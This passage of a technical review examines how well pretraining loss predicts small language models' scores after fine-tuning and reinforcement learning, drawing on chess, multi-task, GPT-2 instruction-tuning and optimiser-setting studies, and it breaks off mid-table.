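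Lower pretraining loss went with better puzzle-solving after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was strong at a reference of $10^{16}$ operations (−0.93) and stronger at $10^{20}$ (−0.99), but the second figure is partly an extrapolation. By the study's method of counting operations, the 20-million-parameter model would use fewer than $10^{19}$ in 5,000 steps, even with the longest permitted responses, so its score at $10^{20}$ comes from extending a fitted line.

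Loss predicted performance less closely after SFT alone than after reinforcement learning. This may be because, under the formula, two models with equal loss reach the same score at $C_{\text{ref}}$, so if one improves faster because it had more pretraining tokens, it must start from a lower score. Loss would therefore be a less reliable guide for a builder who stops after SFT than for one who goes on to extensive reinforcement learning.

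Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for language, using a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained mainly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again solved more problems after this training.

This is the best evidence that an advantage in pretraining loss can survive tuning in small models, but chess is an unusually favourable case. The models have an 81-token vocabulary, and every held-out token is part of a chess game, so unlike with ordinary text, nearly all of the loss concerns the skill the puzzles test. A program can also check a chess solution exactly, whereas many requests have no single right response. The study measured puzzle and mathematics accuracy, not instruction following.

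### How often the relation holds

Averaging across tasks or choosing them carefully may make the relation look more regular than it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined Gadre and colleagues' results for each of the 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) where accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

The other 28 tasks did not follow this pattern. On some, models with lower loss did worse. On others, performance improved and then declined as loss fell, or the reverse. Some tasks showed no trend, or a trend obscured by noise. On a few, accuracy stayed flat and then jumped, as Du and colleagues had seen on exam questions. In these cases, lower loss is still the right choice, but predicting performance from weaker models is nearly impossible.

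The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit a simple curve well enough to extrapolate. That is a stricter requirement than ranking two models correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that loss picks the worse model 61% of the time. It is also consistent with the accurate prediction for 17 tasks, which was for an average and excluded tasks that were too hard for small models. But because most tasks didn't fit, a builder can't assume a relation between loss and performance on a new task, such as instruction following, without checking.

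Which training dataset gives better performance at the same loss can also depend on the held-out text used to measure that loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the held-out text came from C4, but worse when it was computer code.

Differences in the test procedure also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared results on the same tasks for Gadre and colleagues' models and for 200 checkpoints from *DataDecide*. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell irregularly with loss in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in the *DataDecide* checkpoints. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices.

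In very small models, poor training settings can hide even the relation between size and loss. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not reliably estimate a scaling law from 16 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one from 256.

### Instruction following across sizes

None of these researchers compared pretraining loss with IFEval scores or with judged chat quality. Gadre and colleagues left post-training and real-world use to future work. Farajidizaji and Raina found that larger Qwen models failed to follow a changed instruction less often, which fits the pattern of lower loss going with better performance, but they didn't report losses.

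A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would train base models of several sizes on the same data, record their losses on the same held-out text, tune them all the same way, and test them on IFEval and open-ended requests. They would also need to include models of different sizes with equal loss, as Du and colleagues did. Otherwise, better results from larger models could reflect some other advantage of size, such as being better at tracking several constraints at once. Until someone runs this test, the claim that lower loss brings better instruction following across sizes is a reasonable inference from accuracy, and the chess results make it more plausible.

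### Why the pattern may not hold at one size

Models of the same size usually have similar losses, and such a narrow range can hide a real relation between loss and performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho found an example in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The *DataDecide* checkpoints came from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but their losses were still too close together to show a trend on BoolQ. A trend appeared in the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range of losses.

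Something other than loss may also explain the relation across sizes. When developers scale up, they usually increase parameters, data and computation together, and the loss falls as a result. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* holds tokens per parameter constant and describes accuracy using only the training budget and two fitted constants, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. In such a series, the models fall in the same order whether sorted by budget, parameter count or loss, so if performance correlates well with one of these, it correlates well with the others.

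Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes with two recipes each. At every size, recipe Y gives the lower loss but recipe X gives the better score, so a developer who chose the recipe with the lower loss would pick the worse-scoring one.

| Parameters | Recipe | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | X | 2.92 | 41 |
| 0.5 billion | Y | 2.88 | 39 |
| 1 billion | X | 2.72 | 47 |
| 1 billion | Y | 2.68 | 45 |
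| 2 billion | X | 2.52 | 53 |
| 2 billion | Y | 2.48 | 51 |

Across all six models, ranking by loss gives a pairwise accuracy of 80% and a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by score. Yet in every comparison between models of the same size, the one with lower loss scores worse. Adding more sizes would improve the overall figures and make this problem harder to see. With ten sizes, pairwise accuracy would be 95%, but a developer choosing a recipe by loss would still choose the worse one every time.

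The equal-loss comparisons by Du and colleagues are the best reason to think that real models aren't like this, because they show that loss provides information that size alone does not. Their models also differed in the amount of training text, so the result should extend to two models of one size that differ only in being trained on different amounts of the same text. But Du and colleagues kept the architecture and data mixture fixed, and a builder choosing among models of one size often wants to vary these. Liu and colleagues, who found different accuracy at equal loss in their own experiments, also cite earlier work in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same loss.

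Lourie and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of loss. Drawing on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they argue that models with equal loss have similar abilities despite differences in size, architecture, training settings or even tokeniser, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. In their own check, two transformer designs at three sizes between 4 and 134 million parameters fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss on several simple tests. They didn't tune these models to follow instructions. They also warn that changing the pretraining data breaks the correspondence, so loss can't be used to choose between datasets, which is one of its most common uses at a single model size.

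## Models of one size trained on different data or objectives

A developer who has fixed a model's size still has to choose its training data and sometimes its objective, the prediction task used in pretraining. Doubts about using loss to make these choices date back to at least 2022, when *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning by a Large-scale Language Model* (Shin, Lee and colleagues) reported that lower perplexity did not always go with better results from prompts containing worked examples. The study compared versions of a Korean language model trained on different kinds of text, and it did not examine tuning.

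Zeng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models after tuning, measuring accuracy on question answering and commonsense reasoning. Giles Thomas, a programmer who blogs about training language models, instead measured responses to general instructions, in a smaller and noisier set of experiments. Their results differ on whether loss is a useful predictor, and most of the difference seems to come from what varied between the models.

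### Fifty variants of a one-billion-parameter model

Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, each on 100 billion tokens. Thirty-five of the variants combine seven training objectives with five learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another is span corruption, in which the model fills in short stretches of text that have been removed, about 15% of the tokens in total. A third is prefix language modelling, in which the model is given the start of a passage and learns to predict the rest. The other four are mixtures.

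The remaining 15 variants differ in their training data. Some are trained on different proportions of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, some only on documents of a certain length, and some on documents that begin with a label naming their source.

The researchers fine-tuned every variant separately on each dataset. Five datasets test commonsense reasoning, four contain questions that the model answers using retrieved documents, and two contain questions that it answers from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether the one with the lower perplexity also had the higher average score on each of these three groups of datasets. They measured perplexity on the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, code, books and scientific papers.

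The variant with lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in 33.2% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38.0% for questions answered with documents and 35.4% for questions answered from memory. Random guessing would have been more accurate, and noise alone can't explain results this far below 50%. Perplexity was even less accurate when the fine-tuned scores were far apart, where a weak but real predictor should do best.

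The pattern is clear at the extremes of perplexity. The variant with the highest perplexity, 3.27, was trained only on span corruption, at the highest learning rate. It scored 75.3 on commonsense reasoning, level with the best of the 50 variants. A variant trained only on next-token prediction, at the lowest learning rate, had a perplexity of 2.53, level with the lowest. It scored 69.8, and only two variants scored lower.

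### What differed within each pair

These percentages pool comparisons that few developers would make. A model trained only on span corruption was trained on a different task from the one ordinary perplexity measures, so its perplexity is high whether or not it fine-tunes well. Builders of small chat models nearly always use next-token prediction for every candidate, so they need to know how well perplexity predicts results when the candidates differ in some other way.

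The study's appendix lists the settings, perplexity and commonsense score of every variant. The counts below include only pairs of variants that differ in one respect, leave out ties, and use commonsense scores to one decimal place.

| What differed | Pairs | Lower perplexity was right |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 64 | 8 (13%) |
| Objective only | 103 | 27 (26%) |
| Data only | 64 | 27 (42%) |

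The different objectives therefore explain only part of perplexity's failure to predict fine-tuned scores. Differences in learning rate made it an even worse predictor. Higher learning rates usually gave both higher perplexity and better fine-tuned scores, so the model with lower perplexity almost always had the worse score. The effect was large for span corruption and most of the mixed objectives, but much smaller among the five variants that used only next-token prediction, whose losses differed by less than 0.02 nats and whose scores differed by about a point.

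Pairs that differ only in their data most closely resemble a real choice between datasets. In these pairs, the model with lower perplexity still scored higher slightly less often than guessing would predict, but one variant in each of two groups accounts for the shortfall. The first group has 11 variants trained on next-token prediction. The one trained on the full data mixture, with no filtering or labels, had the lowest perplexity but beat only one of the other ten on commonsense reasoning. The second group has six variants trained on prefix language modelling, and its full-mixture variant had both the lowest perplexity and the lowest score. Without these two variants, the model with lower perplexity scored higher in 26 of 49 pairs, or 53%.

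The held-out text may have favoured the variants trained on the full mixture. Both that mixture and the Pile contain web pages, code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site for programmers. A variant trained only on web pages had seen less text of the kinds in the test, and in the first group its loss was 0.08 nats higher than the full-mixture variant's. It still scored 71.6 on commonsense reasoning, compared with 70.9 for the full-mixture variant. Training on scientific papers and code helps a model predict similar text, but it may do little for questions about everyday situations. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

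The data-only result is also weak evidence either way. The 64 pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 17 variants. Two of the variants with length filters have the same perplexities and prompt scores as their labelled counterparts, which looks like a copying error, though leaving out the duplicates does not change the 42%. The fine-tuned scores within each group span less than 3 points, little more than the variation that random seeds alone caused in Magnusson and colleagues' base models, and Zeng and colleagues report only one score per variant. Perplexity appears to have given no help in choosing between these datasets, but the figures are too noisy to show that it was misleading.

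### Predictors that did better

Zeng and colleagues tried several other measurements that a developer can make before fine-tuning. One was perplexity on a span-corruption task, where the model fills in missing stretches of the same held-out text. The others were few-shot scores, which measure how well a model does a task when the prompt contains worked examples. The prompts contained one example for commonsense reasoning and five for the other two groups.

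| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot commonsense score | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

The few-shot score with documents was the best single predictor overall, and it predicted the other two groups about as well as any other predictor. The few-shot score from memory predicted worse than guessing, even for the same questions after fine-tuning. A base model's score on a task is therefore not necessarily a good predictor of its score on that task after tuning.

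The study's design somewhat favoured the two strong predictors. Models trained on span corruption tend to do well on span-corruption perplexity, and in this study they also tended to fine-tune well, so the measure partly reflects which objective a variant used. For pairs that differ only in data, its accuracy on commonsense reasoning is 60% according to the appendix figures (38 of 63 untied pairs), compared with 70% over all pairs. The 60% is still better than the accuracy of ordinary perplexity on much the same pairs. The few-shot score with documents similarly reflects the learning rate in part. All 12 variants that combined one of the two highest learning rates with an objective other than pure next-token prediction scored above 42, and every other variant scored below 40.

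The researchers then trained a classifier to combine the five measurements. For each pair of variants, it received both values of every measurement, along with their difference and product, and predicted which variant would score better after fine-tuning. They trained it on pairs from 30 variants, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Its accuracy was 75.3% on commonsense reasoning, 72.7% on questions with documents and 75.3% on questions from memory. A classifier trained on one group of tasks did nearly as well on the others.

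The classifier was wrong on about a quarter of pairs, mostly those with similar fine-tuned scores. It was right about half the time when the two scores were almost the same, and about 90% of the time on the most widely separated fifth of pairs. A developer could use it to shortlist variants for fine-tuning, since the best variant was always among its top seven or eight candidates.

Ordinary perplexity was one of the classifier's more influential inputs, although it was the worst predictor on its own. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to favor the variant with higher perplexity. Always choosing that variant would have been right in about 62% to 67% of pairs, close to the accuracy of span-corruption perplexity. This rule should not be adopted, because its success depends on the particular objectives and learning rates in the study. The classifier may depend on them too,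 since its training and test variants came from the same set of 50.

None of the fine-tuned scores measure instruction following. Each variant was fine-tuned separately on each dataset's training examples, so it never had to interpret a new kind of request.

### GPT-2-sized models tuned on general instructions

Thomas's experiments, which ran from January to August 2026, come closer to how people use a chat model. Using code based on a textbook by Sebastian Raschka, he trained models with the design of GPT-2 small, the smallest of the models OpenAI released in 2019. Most of them saw about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, or 20 for each of their 163 million parameters. He compared them with OpenAI's GPT-2 small and with GPT-2 medium, which has more than twice as many parameters. He measured loss on 19.7 million tokens of FineWeb that he kept out of training.

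Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30*, uses SFT to tune each base model on examples from Alpaca, a set of requests with responses written by a larger language model. One request is to rewrite "The car is very fast" with a simile. Of these examples, 85% are for tuning, 5% for validation, and 10%, or 110 requests, for testing. Tuning stops when the loss on the validation set rises after an epoch, a full pass through the tuning examples. The tuned model then responds to the test requests, and a larger OpenAI model scores each response from 0 to 100.

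This tests a wider range of requests than Zeng and colleagues did, but the score still mixes instruction following with knowledge. For example, one request asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. One of Thomas's models answered Sarah Palin, which follows the request in every respect except that it is false, and the judge normally gave it zero. Another answered that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is *Pride and Prejudice*. A score that separated understanding the request from knowing the answer would rate these two replies very differently.

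### Judge noise and a faulty script

Thomas first had the judge score each model in a separate session. He noticed that the judge occasionally gave the Sarah Palin answer a few points for naming a real person, so a model's average depended partly on how lenient the judge was in that session. He then changed the prompt to include every model's response to a request, in shuffled order. An unusually strict or lenient judgement now affects all the models' scores on that request.

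Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, measured the remaining noise by having the judge score the same responses from 13 models three times. A single model's scores varied by up to 2.1 points. But all 13 models scored lower in the third run than in the first, so a change in the judge's overall strictness caused much of the variation, and the ranking changed less than the scores. His rule of thumb is to ignore differences of a point or two.

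Repeating the judging doesn't remove other sources of noise. With only 110 requests, the average would have a standard error of almost 3 points if scores on individual requests had a standard deviation of 30. The length of tuning also affects scores. One FineWeb model averaged 18.2 with the original stopping rule, but scored 13.5 after exactly four epochs and 15.9 after exactly seven.

Two pairs of models were harder to explain. The models in each pair had the same starting weights, data and settings, but one trained on a single graphics processor and the other on eight. In the first pair, the losses were 3.538 and 3.578, and the average scores were 18.7 and 11.9. In the second, the losses were 3.684 and 3.692, and the scores were 13.4 and 17.1. Run-to-run randomness in pretraining did not cause these differences, because Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, had found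 that repeating a training run on other machines more than a month later gave exactly the same weights. Neither way of training was consistently better, since the single-processor model scored higher in only one of the pairs.

Part of the explanation was a bug in the tuning program, which was meant to restore the model from the epoch before the validation loss rose. Thomas explains in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* that the program had stored a reference to the model's current weights instead of a copy, so restoring them did nothing and every model kept its last, harmful epoch of tuning. When Thomas fixed the bug, he also made the program use the whole validation set instead of the first five batches, and he suspects that he corrected a wrong setting for two models at the same time.

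The scores of the two OpenAI models barely changed, but several of his own models changed rank. One rose from 14.7 to 20.7, moving from 11th to third out of 16. Another fell from 13.7 to 8.9 and finished last. The gap in the second near-identical pair shrank to 1.3 points, which is within the noise. It had also been below 2 points when he tuned for a fixed number of epochs, which bypassed the faulty code. The gap in the first pair was still 3.9 points, and the model with the slightly lower loss remained ahead in every test.

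The corrections made loss look like a much better predictor. Over the same 16 models, the rank correlation between lower loss and higher score rose from 0.23 to 0.53, going by Thomas's published figures. When a study finds no relation between loss and instruction following, the reason may just be an error in its tuning or scoring code, and few researchers publish enough detail for a reader to notice one.

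### The effect of the held-out text

Thomas later added two models and rescored all 18. He doesn't give a correlation, but his table of losses and scores is enough to calculate one. Positive values mean lower loss went with a higher score.

| Models | Number | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 18 | 0.57 | 71% |
| Thomas's own models | 16 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Thomas's own models trained on FineWeb | 14 | 0.71 | 78% |

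Removing OpenAI's two models lowers the correlation, partly because GPT-2 medium is larger and has both the lowest loss and the highest score. The last row also leaves out two models that Thomas trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb. These two had the highest losses, 4.13 and 4.17 nats, but their scores of 17.4 and 17.6 were in the top half. A model trained on ordinary FineWeb had a lower loss, 3.94 nats, but scored only 8.7.

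The held-out text came from ordinary FineWeb. The 14 FineWeb models were trained on similar text, while the two FineWeb-Edu models were trained mostly on textbook-like pages and then tested on all kinds of web text, including shopping pages and forum posts. The FineWeb-Edu models' high loss reflects both how well they predict language in general and how unfamiliar the test text was, but only the first is likely to matter for following instructions. Among models trained on the same kind of text, unfamiliarity affects every loss in much the same way, so the remaining differences are more informative.

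Other small models, trained on FineWeb-Edu, also do better on text that resembles their training data. The model card *gpt2-124m-fineweb* describes a 124-million-parameter model trained on 7.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Its loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text is 3.08, compared with about 3.29 for OpenAI's GPT-2 small. But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, it scores 23% and GPT-2 small scores 33%. Submarat's model card *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b* describes a model that beats GPT-2 on tests of school knowledge but does worse on narrative and encyclopedic text, which FineWeb-Edu's filtering leaves under-represented. A developer can therefore make either FineWeb-Edu or a more general dataset look better by choosing which text to measure loss on.

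Held-out text from one candidate dataset is a poor basis for choosing between datasets, because it favors that candidate regardless of quality. Text that resembles none of the candidates is fairer, though a mixture such as the Pile can still be closer to one than another, as may have happened in Zeng and colleagues' study. Text that resembles the requests and responses a finished model will handle would be better still.

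The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 deserves some caution because it depends on only two models. With 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The models also form two clusters. Thomas trained nine with PyTorch, a standard software library, and five with a later program written in another library, JAX. The JAX models have lower losses and mostly better scores. Loss predicted scores less well among the more similar models within each cluster, where the rank correlation is 0.40 for JAX and 0.35 for PyTorch. Much of the 0.71 therefore comes from the difference between the two clusters.

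Even so, loss was a far better predictor here than in Zeng and colleagues' study, where the model with the lower loss was the better one in only about a third of pairs. Thomas's FineWeb models were all trained on next-token prediction, using the same kind of text that he used to measure loss, and they differed mainly in how well or how long they had trained. A lower loss then mostly means better training. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same text had similar accuracy when their losses were equal.

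### Why GPT-2 small scored higher than models with lower loss

OpenAI's GPT-2 small is the most striking exception in Thomas's results. In the scoring of all 18 models, it scored 25.66 with a loss of 3.500, while his lowest-loss model scored 18.75 with a loss of 3.325. The difference of almost 7 points is well beyond the judge's noise, and GPT-2 small stayed ahead of all his models of similar size after repeated runs of the judge, changes of judge and the correction of the bug. GPT-2 small is also smaller, at about 124 million parameters, because OpenAI used one table of weights both to read tokens and to predict them, while Thomas used two.

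Thomas points out that the loss comparison put GPT-2 small at a disadvantage. It used FineWeb text, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small on WebText, an unpublished collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On text equally unfamiliar to both models, GPT-2 small might well have had the lower loss, which would leave less to explain. Comparing the two models on several collections that neither was trained on would take little compute and help show how much less.

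GPT-2 small also tuned faster than Thomas's models. Its validation loss started to rise after two epochs, while theirs usually took between three and seven. He interprets this as a sign that OpenAI's weights started closer to a good solution for following instructions, in a part of the space of weights that his own training did not reach. This resembles the mathematical result that models with equal losses can have weights that respond differently to tuning. His interpretation does not explain what put OpenAI's weights there, and Thomas considers three possible causes.

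**Data quality.** The upvotes may have selected better pages than FineWeb's automatic filters did. The FineWeb-Edu models also trained on selected pages, and their good scores support this idea. Thomas at first suspected that these models knew more facts, which would help with requests like the one about *Pride and Prejudice*. But one of the two models is a copy of the other trained on 3 billion more tokens, which should have taught it more facts, and it scored 17.4 while the shorter-trained model scored 17.6. Before he fixed the bug, the longer-trained model usually did worse than the other. He has not trained a model on anything like WebText, so data quality is a plausible cause that has not been tested directly.

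**Overtraining.** WebText held roughly 10 billion tokens, and Thomas estimates from a third party's report that OpenAI made about 42 training passes through it. He calls these numbers shaky. If they are right, GPT-2 small trained on about 3,400 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which is close to the figure for a current small model such as SmolLM3.

To test the idea, Thomas trained two models for twice as long as before, one on 6.4 billion different tokens and the other on the usual 3.2 billion tokens twice. He wrote down his predictions first, and gave a 70% chance that both would beat his existing models at following instructions. Both losses fell as he expected, to 3.325 and 3.326, from 3.419 for the same design with the usual training. The instruction scores hardly changed:

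| Model | Loss | First judge run | Second judge run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 3.419 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| Twice as many tokens | 3.325 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Same tokens twice | 3.326 | 18.5 | 19.5 |

Lowering the loss by more than 0.09 nats raised the score by about one point at most. The two longer-trained models also swapped places between judge runs, and another of Thomas's models, with a loss of 3.420, beat both each time. Developers act on many gaps smaller than 0.09 nats, so it is useful to know how little a lower loss may help at this size. Overtraining could still be the cause of GPT-2 small's advantage, because Thomas trained only to about 40 tokens per parameter. Very long training can also do harm, since later checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model were worse after tuning than earlier ones.

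**Dropout.** Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal signals at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Thomas considered whether 10% dropout during pretraining could produce weights that adapt better to a new task. Two of his JAX models differ in this setting, and the one with dropout had a higher loss (3.477 versus 3.420) and a lower score (16.7 versus 20.3). Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-2 small's advantage, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

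Thomas takes up dropout during tuning in the fourth part of the series. Until then he had tried to tune each model with the same dropout setting as in its pretraining. In an early draft of that post, he noticed that the settings files he had been using for OpenAI's weights had dropout at zero, so he had tuned OpenAI's models without dropout and some of his own with it. With about 900 training examples and several passes over them, that setting could easily affect how soon a model starts to overfit and how well it responds afterwards. Some of the differences he had attributed to pretraining may therefore come from unequal tuning, but this can't explain the whole gap, since the JAX models he tuned without dropout also scored well below GPT-2 small.

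## Models of one size trained with different optimiser settings

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. Several studies from 2026 found optimiser settings that raise the pretraining loss but still improve the model after fine-tuning. Most of the improvements are small, and only one of these studies measured instruction following. The findings are unexpected because validation loss ought to be most dependable when models differ only in their optimiser settings. Such models share an architecture, a tokeniser and training data, so the held-out text gives none of them an advantage, and Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data performed alike when their losses were equal.

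### Learning-rate decay and weight decay

The learning rate (the step size) usually rises from zero to its peak during a short warm-up at the start of training, then falls later in the run, a phase called learning-rate decay. Large steps make quick progress but overshoot, so the weights bounce around a low point of the loss. Smaller steps let them settle into it, and the loss drops. Linear and cosine schedules lower the rate over the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only towards the end.

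Weight decay is a separate setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_t-\gamma_t u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a weight at step t, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, $u_t$ is the update that the optimiser computes from the loss, and λ is the weight decay. With the usual default of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, each step shrinks the weight by 0.004%. If the updates never offset this shrinkage, a weight would halve in about 17,000 steps, or about 1,700 with λ = 1, so only weights that keep helping to reduce the loss stay large.

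### Pretraining at a constant learning rate

Yano and colleagues, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of never lowering the learning rate during pretraining. They trained seven 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and seven 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. At each size, one model kept a constant rate after the warm-up. The other six used a linear, cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedule that ended at either a tenth of the peak rate or zero. They then ran SFT on every model using Tülu 3, an open collection of requests and responses.

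At 1 billion parameters, the constant-rate model's loss was 0.071 nats higher than the lowest among the decayed models, but its average score after SFT was 0.3 points higher than the highest among them. At 8 billion, which is above the small range, its loss was 0.127 nats higher and its score 1.1 points higher. These loss differences are large for models of one size. Thomas had to double the length of training to lower the loss by about 0.09 nats.

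A developer who chose on loss would lose more than 0.3 points, because the decayed model with the lowest loss did not have the best score. The lowest-loss 1-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1 after SFT, compared with 54.4 for the constant-rate model.

The average combines scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions). The 1-billion-parameter model trained with a constant learning rate scored 1.5 points higher on TruthfulQA, 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval and 0.7 lower on MMLU than the best one trained with a decaying rate. Little of the overall gain therefore comes from instruction following.

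Yano and colleagues repeated the comparison with a mid-training stage. At the smaller size, they also repeated it with 2 trillion pretraining tokens, roughly 2,000 per parameter. In the table, "decayed" includes models whose learning rate fell only during mid-training.

| Model and training | Extra loss at constant rate | Gain in average score | AlpacaEval, constant rate | AlpacaEval, lowest-loss model | AlpacaEval, best decayed model |
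|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.071 | 0.3 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| 1B, mid-training | 0.062 | 0.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, mid-training | 0.055 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| 8B | 0.127 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| 8B, mid-training | 0.102 | 1.1 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

The average score rose in every row, but the AlpacaEval score did not always rise with it. After mid-training, the average also includes mathematics, reading and reasoning tests, and at 8 billion parameters gains on these tests outweighed lower scores on AlpacaEval and MMLU. The constant-rate model scored 54.7 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, compared with 47.3 for the best decayed model, and 36.4 on a reading comprehension test, compared with 29.9.

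The AlpacaEval figures are much higher than those on the public leaderboard because each model was compared with a constant-rate model of the same size, tuned with a very low learning rate, rather than with GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 70B was the judge. The weaker opponent is a sensible way to separate small models, which would nearly always lose to GPT-4 Turbo. But if the test used all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the 95% margin on a gap between two models is about 4 points without a prompt-by-prompt comparison. The only difference clearly outside that margin is the best decayed model's 5.6-point lead at 8 billion parameters after mid-training.

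The tuning was fair in that every model went through the same search over SFT learning rates, but the researchers chose each model's rate by its AlpacaEval score and then reported that same score, which inflates all the results somewhat. Some of the chosen rates, such as 0.0003, are missing from the published list of rates they tried. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether a 0.3-point gain would replicate.

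Loss was somewhat better at ranking the decayed models against each other. In the original runs without mid-training, the decayed model with the lower loss had the higher AlpacaEval score in 8 of 13 untied pairs at 1 billion parameters and 11 of 15 at 8 billion. In all 12 pairs that included a constant-rate model, the model with the lower loss had the lower score, because the constant-rate model had both the highest loss and the highest AlpacaEval score at each size. Loss may therefore be a safer guide for a developer comparing candidates with similar schedules than for one deciding whether to decay the learning rate.

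### Why decay could make tuning harder

Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. The curvature of the loss was two to three times as high around their decayed 1-billion-parameter models as around the constant-rate one. Across the seven models, curvature and score after SFT had a Pearson correlation of −0.71, but with so few models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. O'Neill and colleagues also found flatness an unreliable predictor in their main comparison of tuned models.

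Following single runs gives better evidence that learning-rate decay itself matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion) in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Both models trained at a constant learning rate until a late decay phase. The researchers added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. This sensitivity stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The general ability that SmolLM3 lost during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

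This loss of earlier abilities during later training is called catastrophic forgetting. It matters to users because an assistant needs its general knowledge as well as the behaviour it learns in later training. But Rofin and colleagues did not test how well the tuned models followed instructions, and they acknowledge that the matching timing does not prove that decay caused the change.

They also found that fine-tuning a sharper checkpoint has much the same effect as fine-tuning a flatter one at a higher rate. Tuning every model at one rate may therefore understate how well a decayed model can perform. The rates that Yano and colleagues selected are consistent with this. In the original 1-billion-parameter runs, the constant-rate model did best at a tuning rate of 0.0003, and all six decayed models did best at 0.0001.

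Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, partly replicated the result on decay in much smaller models, of 20 to 150 million parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and compared models with the same loss on the new data. A 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens had the lowest pretraining loss when the learning rate decayed over the last 20% of the run, but there was less forgetting when the decay took only 5%, the shortest period they tried. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they raised the pretraining loss.

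The same study tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for flat solutions directly. Each step first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the update using the shifted weights. The 60-million-parameter model trained this way forgot 80% less when fine-tuned on code. SAM also reduced forgetting when models had the same pretraining loss, so its effect was not simply that of a shorter training run.

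The benefit was smallest on Tülu 3, the only instruction-following dataset of the five. Watts and colleagues suggest that its text is closer to the pretraining data, so tuning on it disturbs the model less. If so, the benefit for chat models may be smaller than experiments on code or music suggest. Flatness may still help a chat model keep its abilities when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, as developers often do to fit a model on a phone. After the researchers used SAM for 50 billion tokens of mid-training on OLMo 2 1B, the model lost 40% less ability from this rounding.

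### Weight decay and plasticity

Plasticity is how much a base model gains from a given amount of further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han and colleagues studied how plasticity depends on weight decay during pretraining. They fine-tuned each base model separately on 12 tasks. Six require written reasoning in areas such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, five test language understanding and common sense, and one concerns safety. They measured plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which can also be higher because the model was better before fine-tuning.

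The best weight decay for pretraining loss was often lower than the best for reasoning after fine-tuning:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for loss | Best for fine-tuned reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
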